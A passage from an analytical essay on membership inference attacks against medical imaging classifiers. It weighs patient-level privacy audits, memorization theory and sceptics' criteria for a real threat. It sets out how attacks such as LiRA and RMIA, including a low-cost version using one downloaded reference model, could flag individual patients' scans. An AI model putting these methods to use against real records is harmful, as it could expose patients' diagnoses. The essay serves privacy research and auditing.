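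Training length mattered about as much as the size of the classifier. When Askari and Golnari stopped training the larger classifier after five passes through the data instead of 30, only 2.9% of patients scored 0.9 or more, with no loss of diagnostic AUC. They treat the RAD-DINO figures as an upper bound because that model's own training data included CheXpert. With BiomedCLIP, a more general biomedical model, the share rose from zero for the linear classifier to 2.9% for the larger one.

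### Who is among the most exposed

Knolle and colleagues then took the 1% of records with the highest scores in each of four datasets and compared their mix of patients with that of the whole dataset. They report the relative change in each group's share, (observed − expected)/expected. A group that makes up 5% of the dataset and 10% of the most exposed records has a relative change of +100%.

| Dataset | Group | Relative change among the most exposed 1% |
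|---|---|---|
| EMBED | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% |
| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |
| EMBED | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% |
| EMBED | Benign findings | +60% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with Medicaid insurance | +126% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Black patients | +31% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with a cancer diagnosis | +18% |

Suspicious mammograms were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset as a whole. Yet Knolle and colleagues trained the EMBED models only to grade breast density, without tumour labels. A patient's record can therefore be more exposed because of a feature unrelated to the model's purpose. In this case, that feature is also what the patient would least want others to know, although the attack reveals only that her mammogram was in the training set.

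Most groups with a large excess contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records. Across all comparisons, though, the negative correlation between a group's size and its excess was only weak to moderate, so size is at most part of the explanation. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also reports consistently higher leakage for minority subgroups across several datasets and several methods of making a model fairer.

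Every dataset has a most exposed 1%, even one where no patient scores above 0.95, so a relative change of +126% shows how unevenly the risk falls but not how large it is. The significance tests probably also make the differences look more certain than they are. Knolle and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which treats records as independent, but the average woman in EMBED has about 18 mammograms, so a few highly exposed women could supply many of the records in the top 1%. Knolle and colleagues add that differences in breast density probably distort their comparison of racial groups in EMBED.

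Askari and Golnari tested whether a model exposes patients because it picks up their age, sex or race. They compared how easily a simple classifier could read these attributes from each patient's embeddings with the patient's attack score. All 72 associations they tested on CheXpert were statistically equivalent to zero. Patients with an unusual number of findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the dataset tended to be more exposed, but most of the variation between patients remained unexplained even with these features. The results suggest that unusual scans put patients at risk more than demographics as such. A small group can still be over-represented among the exposed patients if its members' scans look unusual compared with everyone else's.

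Diagnostic models are often less accurate for minority groups, partly because they are trained on less data from them. Knolle and colleagues worry that if members of these groups learn that they also bear more of the privacy risk, they may be less willing to contribute data. The next model would then be trained on even fewer of their scans, and could be less accurate for them and reveal more about them.

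### Why accurate models memorize rare cases

To explain why larger and more accurate models leak more, Knolle and colleagues turn to a theory by Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. It concerns the memorization of labels, which Feldman defines for a single training example as

memorization = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

If 90% of models trained with a scan classify it correctly, but only 10% of models trained without it do, the scan's memorization score is 0.8. A membership inference attack exploits much the same difference, but uses the model's confidence rather than whether its answer is right.

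Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many small subpopulations. Chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" might include standard images of otherwise healthy adults, images taken at the bedside with a portable machine, and images of patients with only one lung. A few subpopulations are common, and many are rare. If the rare ones together make up a substantial part of the data, the distribution is long-tailed.

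Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50,000 X-rays, and only one shows a certain rare pattern. If about one patient in 50,000 has this pattern, memorizing its label will help the model get about one more diagnosis right among the next 50,000 patients, but if the pattern never appears again, memorizing it will achieve nothing. No training method can distinguish these cases from a single example. The most accurate strategy is to memorize all such examples, because forgetting them would lose the useful ones along with the useless ones.

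Feldman calculated how much the error rate rises when a model does not fit single examples, meaning those that are the only one from their subpopulation. The calculation used an idealized dataset of 50,000 examples with ten equally common labels, drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are single examples. The best possible method makes errors on about 15% of new cases, and a method that does not fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

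Small groups lose more accuracy if developers limit memorization. In another of Feldman's calculations, a dataset has 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from another, and the two groups are equally varied. Halving the model's ability to memorize adds about 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error rate and about 3.5 to the smaller group's.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections, using a method close to that of the patient audit. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and compared the models trained on each image with those that were not. About 32% of the images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all from the training set reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number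 of random images.

They also looked for single training images that clearly affected how the model classified a particular test image. They found 1,462 test images affected in this way, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended heavily on just one training image. In most cases the two photographs looked alike. The memorized images were a mixture of unusual examples and mistakes, such as wrong labels, which fits Feldman's argument that a training method can't tell the two apart.

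If only one patient in the training set has a particular rare disease, that patient's scan may be the only one that helps the model recognize the disease in the next patient. That scan is also likely to be among the easiest to detect with a membership inference attack. Knolle and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between privacy and performance is "inevitable", particularly for rare diseases.

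That seems too strong to me as a reading of the theory, which concerns models close to the best possible accuracy on long-tailed data.

Feldman's argument is strongest for subpopulations with a single example. With fifty patients who have the same disease, a model can learn the pattern they share, so memorizing any one of them helps it less. Pooling scans of rare diseases from many hospitals might therefore protect patients as well as improve diagnosis. Experiments by Askari and Golnari also show that a model can memorize far more than its accuracy requires, although a diagnostic AUC averaged over common findings would hardly change if the model missed a few rare ones.

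The evidence for the theory comes mostly from photographs and text. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes this evidence but finds it unclear how far some of the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. Knolle and colleagues themselves cite work in which privacy protection reduced accuracy only slightly, so they do not regard the trade-off between privacy and accuracy as prohibitive.

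### When the patient comes back

Memorization can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied how models perform on patients whose earlier records were in the training set. They used chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records, and divided each patient's records by date. They trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients, and compared the models' predictions on the newer records.

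The predictions tended to shift towards the patient's earlier state of health. If a patient whose old scans were healthy developed a new disease, models trained on those scans were more likely to miss it than models trained without them. The average shift was small, but predictions for some records shifted by more than 70 percentage points. In one collection of electrocardiograms, the researchers still detected shifts more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. They found no significant shifts when they divided the models at random, without regard to who was in the training data.

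The type of model made a large difference. On the emergency-department records, 2.25% of later records showed a significant shift with a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), compared with 0.12% with a neural network and 0.04% with logistic regression.

This matters for screening programmes, which often use a model on the same population that supplied its training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves. The traces of a patient's old scans in predictions for new ones also suggest that an attacker might learn something about membership from a later scan, without having the scan used in training, although the signal is weaker.

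### How far to trust the scores

With 100 models on each side, every record's attack AUC is an estimate with some error. The standard formula for its standard error gives about 0.04 when the true AUC is 0.5, and about 0.016 when it is 0.95. (The version in the audit paper contains a misprint, with θ/(1 − θ) where θ/(2 − θ) should stand.)

Taking a patient's highest score biases the result upward, because the maximum favours records whose errors happen to be positive. If a woman had 18 mammograms that did not affect the model and the errors in their scores were independent, her highest score would typically be about 0.57 instead of 0.5. But the same 200 models score all of her images, so the errors are related and the bias is probably smaller. A record with a true AUC of 0.5 would have to be off by about 11 standard errors to reach 0.95, which noise will not produce.

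To see how high patients' highest scores could get by chance, Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, and 99% of patients had a highest score below about 0.61. Using the highest score does, however, bias estimates of whether patients with more images are at greater risk. In their data, the number of images explained 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' highest scores. It explained 4% or less in nearly every case when they used the average score or one random image instead.

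Models trained on random halves of one fixed dataset have many patients in common, so their outputs differ less than those of models trained on fresh samples from the wider population. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) shows that this can make the curves too narrow and the vulnerability estimates too high. The variance can be about half its proper value, so the correction is to divide each standard deviation by √0.5. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) does this in part of an audit of 1,014 maternal health records.

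Applying the correction in full to the formula used by Knolle and colleagues would lower an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88, and one of 0.99 to about 0.95. For a patient with an original AUC of 0.95, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% would fall from 22% to about 7%. This is probably the largest effect the correction could have, because part of the variation between models comes from random starting parameters and random training order, and the overlap between datasets does not reduce that part. The most exposed patients would still have far higher AUCs than the rest, but fewer of them would exceed 0.95.

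Training on half of the patients may also raise the scores somewhat, since each patient counts for more in a smaller training set. Low image resolution probably lowers them. To save computing time, Knolle and colleagues shrank most images to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes one patient's scan from another's. In the skin dataset, the share of highly exposed images was a hundred times higher at 128 pixels wide than at 64. The audit did not test images wider than 128 pixels, but the TorchXRayVision model on Hugging Face takes X-rays 224 pixels wide.

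## The case that the threat is weak in practice

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) uses ideas from statistical disclosure control, the study of how to publish census tables and survey data without exposing the people in them. Researchers in that field judge a release by what an outsider could learn from it about a particular person. Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference usually reveals very little by this standard.

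In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) objects that European rules treat publishing a trained model as about as risky as publishing its training data. Anyone who wants to learn about the data from the model has to attack it first, and the attack may fail.

### Disclosure in published statistics

In disclosure control, identity disclosure means linking a nameless record to a person, and attribute disclosure means learning a confidential fact, such as a diagnosis or an income. Outsiders often link records to people using quasi-identifiers such as age, sex, job and postcode. These are common individually but can be rare in combination, and they may appear next to names in public sources such as electoral rolls.

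An outsider can learn a neighbour's diagnosis without identifying his record, for example by narrowing the candidates to five records that all list the same diagnosis. They can also find his exact record and learn nothing of consequence if it contains nothing confidential.

Machine-learning researchers added membership disclosure to the two older categories, identity and attribute disclosure. Domingo-Ferrer considers it weaker than those two because it neither links a record to a name nor reveals an unknown attribute. Jebreel and colleagues accept that it can cause harm indirectly if the record contains a diagnosis or the whole dataset comes from a sensitive setting. But they call it a threat only if the attacker substantially changes their belief about the person, learns something they would not have learned from population statistics, and can be sure of it.

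### The membership paradox

In Domingo-Ferrer's example, an attacker, Alice, wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a model's training data. She knows a few facts about him and finds that the data included a matching record. Unless the data cover the whole population, she can't be certain the record is Neil's, since someone else may share those characteristics, so Neil can plausibly deny that he was in the data.

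If the data cover only some people, Neil can deny that he is among them. If they cover everyone, as a national census does, he can't, but Alice already knew he was included before she attacked the model. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox.

With complete data, Alice could still learn something else, such as Neil's income, but only if everyone in the data who matches what she knows about him has a similar income. If two matching men earn very different amounts, she can't tell which income is Neil's. Jebreel and colleagues add that her starting knowledge must be realistic, so an attack that works only if she already knows nearly everything about Neil is contrived.

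Both obstacles correspond to standard protections for published data. Statistical offices often release a random sample instead of the full survey. Someone whose combination of age, job and postcode is unique in the sample may share it with people outside the sample, and this is more likely when the sample is smaller. Another protection, l-diversity, ensures that people with the same quasi-identifiers have varied confidential values.

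### Five conditions for a real threat

Jebreel and colleagues turn this into a test. A membership inference attack is a real threat only if all five of these conditions hold:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The training data cover the whole population, people who match the attacker's knowledge share the same confidential value, and that knowledge is plausible |
| No overfitting | The model is at most 10 percentage points more accurate on training data than on new data |
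| Competitive model | The model's accuracy on new data is within 5% of the best published result |
| Reliable inference | The attack finds some members with almost no false positives, and its precision is at least 95% at a membership prior of 10% |
| Affordable cost | The attack needs few extra models, a simple decision rule and few queries |

The reliability condition is strict. At a prior of 10%, the odds of membership are 1 to 9, and a precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so flagging a record as a member must multiply the odds by 171. An attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% must catch at least 17% of members to do this. Liu, Zhao and colleagues published an attack in 2022 that follows a record's loss during training. At that false positive rate, it caught 7.3% of members on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Its precision was 98.65% on an equal mix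 of members and non-members, but would be 89% at a prior of 10%.

Jebreel and colleagues base the cost condition on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which refers to the means an attacker is reasonably likely to use. They rate an attack's cost as low if it needs no extra models, moderate if it needs one, and high if it needs two or more. A complicated decision rule or many queries per target can also raise the rating.

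### Thirteen attacks, 61 tests

They then reviewed 13 black-box attacks on neural-network classifiers, published between 2017 and 2024 and cited 13,738 times in total. The original papers tested these attacks on various datasets, giving 61 attack-dataset pairs. Jebreel and colleagues took the figures from those papers rather than rerunning the attacks, and calculated missing figures where they could.

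| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No overfitting | 10 of the 37 pairs with enough information |
| Competitive model | 12 of the 50 pairs with enough information |
| Both of the above | 7 of 37 pairs |
| Reliable inference | 16 of 61 pairs |
| Low or moderate cost | 5 of 13 attacks |
| All four | none |

The table leaves out sensitive disclosure, which depends on the data rather than the attack. None of the datasets covers a whole population, so by this reasoning no attack on them could disclose an attribute with certainty.

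The seven pairs with realistic models involve only three datasets, all of them easy. Three pairs use MNIST (handwritten digits), three use Adult (census records, for predicting income) and one uses a small table of measurements of breast-tumour cells. On harder image collections, the attacked models were often far less accurate than the best available. Some CIFAR-100 classifiers classified only about 20% of new images correctly, compared with 96% for the best published model.

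Jebreel and colleagues define competitive models as those within 5% of the best accuracy, but the count of 12 uses a cutoff of five percentage points. Nine models meet the written definition. The seven pairs that also avoid overfitting qualify under either cutoff.

The attack by Long, Wang and colleagues (2020) came closest to meeting all the conditions. It is also the most like the patient-level audit, because it attacks only unusual records with few close neighbours. Its precision was 100% against an accurate MNIST model that did not overfit, but it needed 50 extra models and identified just one member. An attack by Watson and colleagues (2022) needed little compute and worked against equally realistic MNIST models, but its precision was only 66% even on an equal mix of members and non-members.

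LiRA and RMIA were much more reliable. For example, LiRA found 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.001%, which gives a precision above 99% even if only 10% of the candidates are members. Jebreel and colleagues reject both attacks mainly because of the models they were tested on and the computation they require.

### How much the counts prove

Two of the conditions, overfitting and competitiveness, concern the models that researchers chose to attack, and an attack tested only on poor models might still work on good ones. For 24 of the 61 pairs, the papers did not report enough to judge overfitting, so some attacks in the total count as unreliable because figures were missing. The survey therefore gives good evidence that researchers have rarely demonstrated the threat under realistic conditions, but it does not show that the threat is small.

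RMIA's result on CIFAR-10 shows how much can depend on a single condition, competitiveness. The attacked model correctly classified 99.9% of its training images and 92.4% of new ones, so it counts as not overfitted, but it isn't competitive because the best published accuracy is 99.5%. Few developers could match that with a small network trained on 25,000 images, and a hospital may well use a model that is some way behind the best. Chest X-ray classifiers vary widely in quality, and many clinical tasks have no agreed benchmark for judging whether a model is competitive.

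The accuracy gap is also a crude test of overfitting. Carlini and colleagues found that models with the same gap could differ a hundredfold in vulnerability, so a model with a small gap can still leak. Better training can weaken the attack, however. When Jebreel, Khalil, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer re-tested LiRA on CIFAR-10, its precision at a 10% prior fell to about 91% with stronger safeguards against overfitting, and to 71% when transfer learning was added.

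The survey includes no hospital scans. Three of its 16 datasets concern health, and all three are tables of numbers or categories: Texas hospital stays, hepatitis patients and the tumour-cell measurements. The hospital stays are the closest to a hospital archive, and on them LiRA, the best-known attack, caught 33% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a 10% prior, that gives a precision of about 97%, which is reliable by the sceptics' own standard. Jebreel and colleagues could not judge whether the model was overfitted, but it probably was, because networks trained on these records in other studies have overfitted badly.

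On the one collection of face images, Labeled Faces in the Wild, a simple threshold attack by Salem and colleagues (2019) caught nearly all the members but also flagged about 43% of non-members. Its precision would be roughly 21% if 10% of the tested images were members. The classifier was right on only about 68% of new faces, while the best published system reaches 99.8%, so the result is little evidence that modern face recognition is either vulnerable or safe.

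The patient audit by Knolle and colleagues partly fills this gap. They attacked accurate models trained with safeguards against overfitting, which is close to what Jebreel and colleagues ask for. Attacks on many patients would still fall far short of the reliability condition, but attacks on the most exposed patients would meet it or come close. For a patient with an attack AUC of 0.95, the true positive rate is about 22% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 96% at a 10% prior. The full correction for overlapping training sets lowers the true positive rate to about 7% and the precision to 89%, just short of the condition.

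These figures assume an attacker who knows both of the patient's curves exactly. Knolle and colleagues needed 200 models to estimate the curves, and an attacker who trained that many would fail the cost condition by a wide margin.

### One downloaded model

RMIA is the strongest challenge to the cost condition. Jebreel and colleagues rate it as high-cost because it uses one to four extra models and many queries. But it also works with only one extra model. In tests by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, that version identified 0.51% of the CIFAR-10 members, about 130 images, before its first false positive. Jebreel and colleagues count other attacks with no false positives as reliable, so by the same rule this one is reliable too.

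RMIA needs the large number of queries because it compares the target record with a pool of other records, but an attacker has to query that pool only once, however many people they check. When Knolle and colleagues attacked the public chest X-ray models, they did not need a separate pool. They queried the target model once for each scan and compared each score with 500 others picked at random from the same batch. An attacker who checks many patients this way needs about one query per patient and a single extra model. That is a moderate requirement by the survey's own scale, and a lower one if the extra model is a free download, as it was here.

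With cost out of the way, the attack on CIFAR-10 fails only the competitiveness condition (leaving sensitive disclosure aside).

Jebreel and colleagues raise another practical objection, that attackers seldom have data or models that closely match the target's. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch by attacking CIFAR-10 models with reference models trained on CINIC-10, a different photograph collection. All the attacks they compared became less effective, but RMIA still outperformed the others. Knolle and colleagues had a similar mismatch, because their reference model was trained on data from Spanish patients and the target models on data from American patients. Their attacks had overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65.

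Those averages do not show whether the low-resource attack can reliably identify any one patient. They are also hard to compare with other results because the members and non-members in this test came from different hospitals. On hospital scans, the evidence for a reliable attack comes from a resource-intensive audit, and researchers have yet to show that an attack needing few resources can be reliable.

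### Deniability when the attacker has the scan

The paradox works best for tables. Neil can say that the matching record belongs to another man of his age in his postcode because many men could fit that description. He can't say this to an attacker who has his chest X-ray, because no other patient has the same image. He can still say that the attack made a mistake, but that depends on the attack's error rate, which the reliability condition already addresses, and not on whether the dataset covers the whole population.

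The sceptics' best reply is that assuming the attacker has the scan is a strong assumption, and that someone who has it may already know the diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues tested attackers with less information, though only on their two non-image datasets. Attack success generally fell, but some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, or had only one of the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram.

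Attacks can also wrongly flag a record because it resembles one in the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks that seem to have few false positives often wrongly flag non-members from the same subpopulation as a member. They suggest that the attacks are better at showing that a model trained on some record of a certain kind than at showing which one. In medical imaging, however, the most similar record is often another scan of the same person. An attacker who flags a woman's 2021 mammogram because the model trained on her 2019 one has still correctly identified her as someone whose data was used.

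The five conditions also have a logical problem. Sensitive disclosure requires training data that cover the whole population, but then everyone is already known to be a member, and an attack can reveal nothing new about membership. Even a perfect attack would therefore fail to meet all five conditions. The survey's evidence rests on the other four conditions and is best weighed separately from this problem.

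Jebreel and colleagues also use two standards of proof. They say that an effective attack should significantly shift the attacker's belief, but they go on to demand certainty. An attack can meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. The invented patient whose chance of membership rose from 1% to 16% could convincingly deny membership in court, yet an insurer setting a premium might act on much less than proof. Jebreel and colleagues concede that uncertain results can give an attacker leads to follow up.

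The paradox is weakest when everyone in the training data has the same disease, a case the sceptics themselves raise. Jebreel and colleagues give HIV and cancer as examples, and Domingo-Ferrer notes that membership then reveals the disease even if the dataset has no column for it. An attacker who correctly identifies one member of a cancer dataset learns that person's diagnosis, even if the data don't cover every cancer patient in the country.

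*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) disputes even this case. If a model's training data are a random selection from a group of lung cancer patients, finding out who was selected reveals nothing new, because everyone in the group was already known to have lung cancer. The criticism is fair for the usual experiments, which draw members and non-members from the same collection. It does not apply to someone who checks whether a neighbour is in the training data without knowing whether the neighbour has cancer.

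Jebreel and colleagues advise developers to check their data for such conditions before release. If the data do not meet the conditions, they recommend avoiding protections that reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy. If the data do, they recommend preventing overfitting and changing the data, for example by training on a random sample or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones.

Sampling would do little to protect patients at a cancer centre. Training on a random half of them halves the chance that any one patient is a member, but an attacker who identifies a member still learns that the patient has cancer. Adding patients without cancer would help more, since membership would no longer imply the diagnosis. A model that detects cancer needs such patients in its training data anyway, but they are no use for training a model that predicts how well a cancer treatment will work.

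## Whether a real attacker could trust the answer

In the patient-level audit, Knolle and colleagues knew which patients had gone into each of their 200 models. An outsider has one finished model and no such list. Someone who wants to act on a positive result, such as an insurer setting a premium, needs to know how often such results are right.

### Two public chest X-ray models

An experiment in the same *Nature* paper comes much closer to an outsider's position. Knolle and colleagues attacked two models from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on CheXpert (Stanford) and one on MIMIC-CXR (Beth Israel Deaconess, in Boston). Their only reference model was the library's PadChest model, trained on X-rays from Spain. They took 25,000 X-rays from each American hospital. In the attack on the CheXpert model, the Stanford X-rays counted as members and the Boston ones as non-members, and in the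 attack on the MIMIC-CXR model the roles were reversed.

The study's RMIA attack drew its comparison pool from the X-rays already being checked, so the model's owner would see no extra queries. The attack did not use altered copies of the scans, which often make an attack stronger, and the work did not need a graphics processor.

With the values that Knolle and colleagues used in RMIA's straight-line estimate, a scan that scores 0.73 on a model trained without it would score only slightly higher on a model trained with it, about 0.77 for the CheXpert model and about 0.75 for the MIMIC-CXR model. The attack AUC was 0.61 for CheXpert and 0.65 for MIMIC-CXR.

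The two models stand in for a private one. Researchers can obtain both datasets, so an attacker who already had a patient's X-ray could search the images for a match instead of attacking the model.

### Membership or hospital style

The two groups came from hospitals that probably differ in their X-ray machines, exposure settings and mix of patients. A model trained at Stanford is probably more confident about Stanford X-rays, including those of patients who were not in its training set. An attack that detected only this difference between hospitals would also score above 0.5.

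Swapping the roles rules out the possibility that Stanford's X-rays are just easier to read. If they were, both models would do better on them, and the attack on the MIMIC-CXR model would score below 0.5, but it scored 0.65. The swap cannot separate the effect of membership from a model's advantage on X-rays from its home hospital, because those X-rays are also its members.

Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would face such a difference too. That is true of an attacker who tries scans from many hospitals, but one who has a named patient's scan will often know which hospital took it. That attacker wants to know whether this Stanford patient, unlike other Stanford patients, was in the training set, and cannot learn this from a comparison with Boston patients.

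A standard check for this problem is to run an attack that ignores the model. According to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), such an attack should do no better than guessing. If it does better, members and non-members can be told apart from the test data alone. This happens with the datasets that researchers commonly use to test attacks on foundation models. Sometimes the members are older than the non-members, and sometimes slightly different procedures produced the two groups. Even when the groups look alike on average, their outliers may still be easy to tell apart, which matters most at very low false positive rates, where results depend on a few extreme cases.

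In *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on MedVAR, their model for generating CT and MRI slices. Their attack used the probabilities the model assigns to each part of a real image. The result is therefore weak evidence of how easily an outsider could attack a diagnostic classifier, but researchers could use the same controls to test one.

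In the MedVAR experiment, researchers paired each member slice with a non-member slice from a nearby position in the same case, so both came from the same patient and hospital. This gave 43,828 pairs. They also trained two simple classifiers that had no access to MedVAR's probabilities. One used only descriptive data, such as the source of the scan, the body region and the slice position. The other used only the image, shrunk to 16 by 16 grey pixels. Both performed close to chance, while the best attack on MedVAR reached an AUC of 0.61. That AUC is therefore good evidence that training left a trace in MedVAR, but the same AUC for the CheXpert model is not good evidence of one.

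The attack on MedVAR would give an attacker only weak evidence of membership. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 3.5% of members. If 10% of the candidate slices were members, only about 28% of the slices it flagged would be members.

Pairing slices within a case shows whether the developers used one particular slice, but not whether they used the patient's data at all. For the X-ray models, the right non-members would be other patients of the same hospital whom the developers left out of training. CheXpert's official validation and test sets together contain only 668 X-rays, which is too few to test the attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a single false positive would give a rate of 0.15%.

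### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez gave the attacker generous resources, with 256 reference models trained on data like the target's, and tested how much of LiRA's success would remain if the developer trained the target well. They used four non-medical datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of traffic signs and a set of shopping records.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three kinds of model. The first followed the setup of the original LiRA experiments. The second added safeguards against overfitting, including heavier distortion of the images, stronger weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The third also started from a base model pretrained on ImageNet.

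| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new images | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| With more safeguards | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| With safeguards and a pretrained base | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The attack became about 20 times less effective while the model became more accurate. The third column helps explain why. The original model was only six percentage points more accurate on training images than on new ones, but its loss on the training images was 71 times lower. LiRA exploits this gap in confidence. Across 41 model configurations, the attack's success rose with the loss ratio, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. A hospital could calculate this ratio for its own model without running an attack.

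The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, which is harder to learn. The share of members caught there fell from 15.8% to 3.1% with the safeguards and to 2.4% with a pretrained base. Hospital data may be closer to this case because many findings are rare. Jebreel and Sánchez warn that scarce or unbalanced data can bring back the gaps that attackers exploit.

### Choosing a threshold without the answers

Most earlier evaluations set the attack's threshold by looking at the target model's members and non-members, which a real attacker can't do. Jebreel and Sánchez treated each of the 256 models as the target in turn. For each target, they found the threshold that suited each of the other 255 models and used the median.

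The table shows the resulting precision on CIFAR-10. The column headings give the false positive rate that the attacker aimed for.

| CIFAR-10 model | Membership prior | Aiming for 0.001% | Aiming for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With more safeguards | 10% | 91% | 73% |
| With safeguards and a pretrained base | 10% | 71% | 37% |
| With more safeguards | 1% | 67% | 22% |
| With safeguards and a pretrained base | 1% | 49% | 5% |

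The stricter threshold gives better precision but flags very few people. With a pretrained base, it identified about 0.08% of members, or roughly 20 of 25,000 images.

These figures come from the version of LiRA that estimates a separate spread for every image. Another version, which uses one spread for all images, worked better against the well-trained models. At the stricter threshold and a 10% prior, its precision was 97% with the safeguards and 84% with a pretrained base. A competent attacker would choose that version. Its 97% precision exceeds the 95% that the sceptics' survey sets for a reliable attack, although training 256 models would fail the survey's cost condition.

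The attacker also cannot tell whether the threshold suits the model they are attacking. With the first version of LiRA and the extra safeguards, the intended false positive rate was 0.001%, but the average was 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. Just one of the 256 targets having a false positive rate of about 7.5% would be enough to explain both the average and the standard deviation. The threshold may have worked well against nearly all the targets, but an attacker who faced the exception would get many false positives without knowing it.

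*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outsider cannot measure the false positive rate needed to prove that a large commercial model was trained on particular data. For an author trying to convince a judge that a company trained on their book, this rate is the chance that the attack would still flag a model produced by the same training process without the book. Measuring it would require repeating the training many times without the book, and the author has neither the training data nor the money.

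An attack's error rate on other records known to be outside the training set (non-members) can differ from its error rate on the record in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained without a certain record has a low loss on it half of the time, by chance, while every other non-member always has a high loss. An attack that flags low losses makes no mistakes on the other non-members, but it wrongly flags that record half of the time when the model was trained without it.

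In one sound test, the data owner picks a marker, such as a nine-digit number, at random from a large set and adds it to the record before anyone collects the data. Later the owner checks how strongly the model prefers that marker to the alternatives. If the model did not train on the record, the marker has at most a 0.1% chance of ranking first out of 1,000. A hospital could use this test to find out whether another institution had trained on its data, but the test does not help someone who has only a patient's existing scan.

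The argument is weaker for medical classifiers than for the very large models it addresses. A small X-ray model takes little compute to train, so an attacker with similar X-rays can imitate the training process many times, as LiRA does with its "out" models. The imitation remains imperfect because the attacker doesn't know who else was in the training set. Unlike a court, an employer or insurer might not ask for proof.

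### Who gets flagged when the experiment is repeated

Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, training a new set of 256 models each time with the same settings but different random seeds. At the stricter threshold, two runs agreed on 954 of the 2,142 images that either flagged. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, only 367 were flagged in all 12. When they also varied the training settings and the type of network, agreement fell to about 2.5%.

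Ranking the images by vulnerability gave steadier results. The correlation between two runs' rankings was about 0.83 over all 50,000 images. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 most vulnerable images (the top 1%), and 134 images were in the top 500 in every run. Of the images that dropped out of the top 500, about 70% were still in the top 3%, and 90% in the top 6%.

One of their results fits less well with the idea that exposure is a fixed property of a scan. They looked for images that the attack detected in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on them, with no false positives in the other 128. About 400 images met this standard in at least one of the 12 runs, but none met it in all 12. The threshold is probably part of the reason. At such a low false positive rate, it depends on a few extreme non-members, and it varied considerably between runs, so a single run with a strict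 threshold could have ruled out every image.

Judging by the re-test, a second set of 200 audit models would probably rank patients similarly, but some names at the very top would change. This matters to a hospital that wants to find and protect only its most exposed patients. Patients can take less comfort from this instability, because a hospital releases one model, and whoever that model exposes stays exposed for as long as copies exist. Jebreel and Sánchez also argue that instability between runs doesn't mean a fixed, deployed model carries no risk.

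### From one patient's score to the odds of being right

The re-test and the patient-level audit can both be right about the same data, because the re-test's true positive rates describe a whole dataset and the audit's scores describe single patients. Suppose that 2% of members have an attack AUC of 0.95 and the attack can only guess about the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would identify about 22% of the exposed group and 0.1% of everybody else, or roughly 0.5% overall, which is also what Jebreel and Sánchez measured with a pretrained base. Their result is consistent with such a group but does not show that one existed in their data. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* describes an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) in which the true positive rate reached 99.9% for an individual record but averaged 4%.

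A patient's AUC can be converted into the precision that an attacker cares about, if the "in" and "out" curves are equally wide:

1. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an AUC of 0.95, that is 1.41 × 1.645, or 2.33.
2. A threshold that flags 0.1% of non-members is 3.09 standard deviations above the centre of the "out" curve. It is therefore 0.76 above the centre of the "in" curve, and about 22% of the "in" curve is beyond it.
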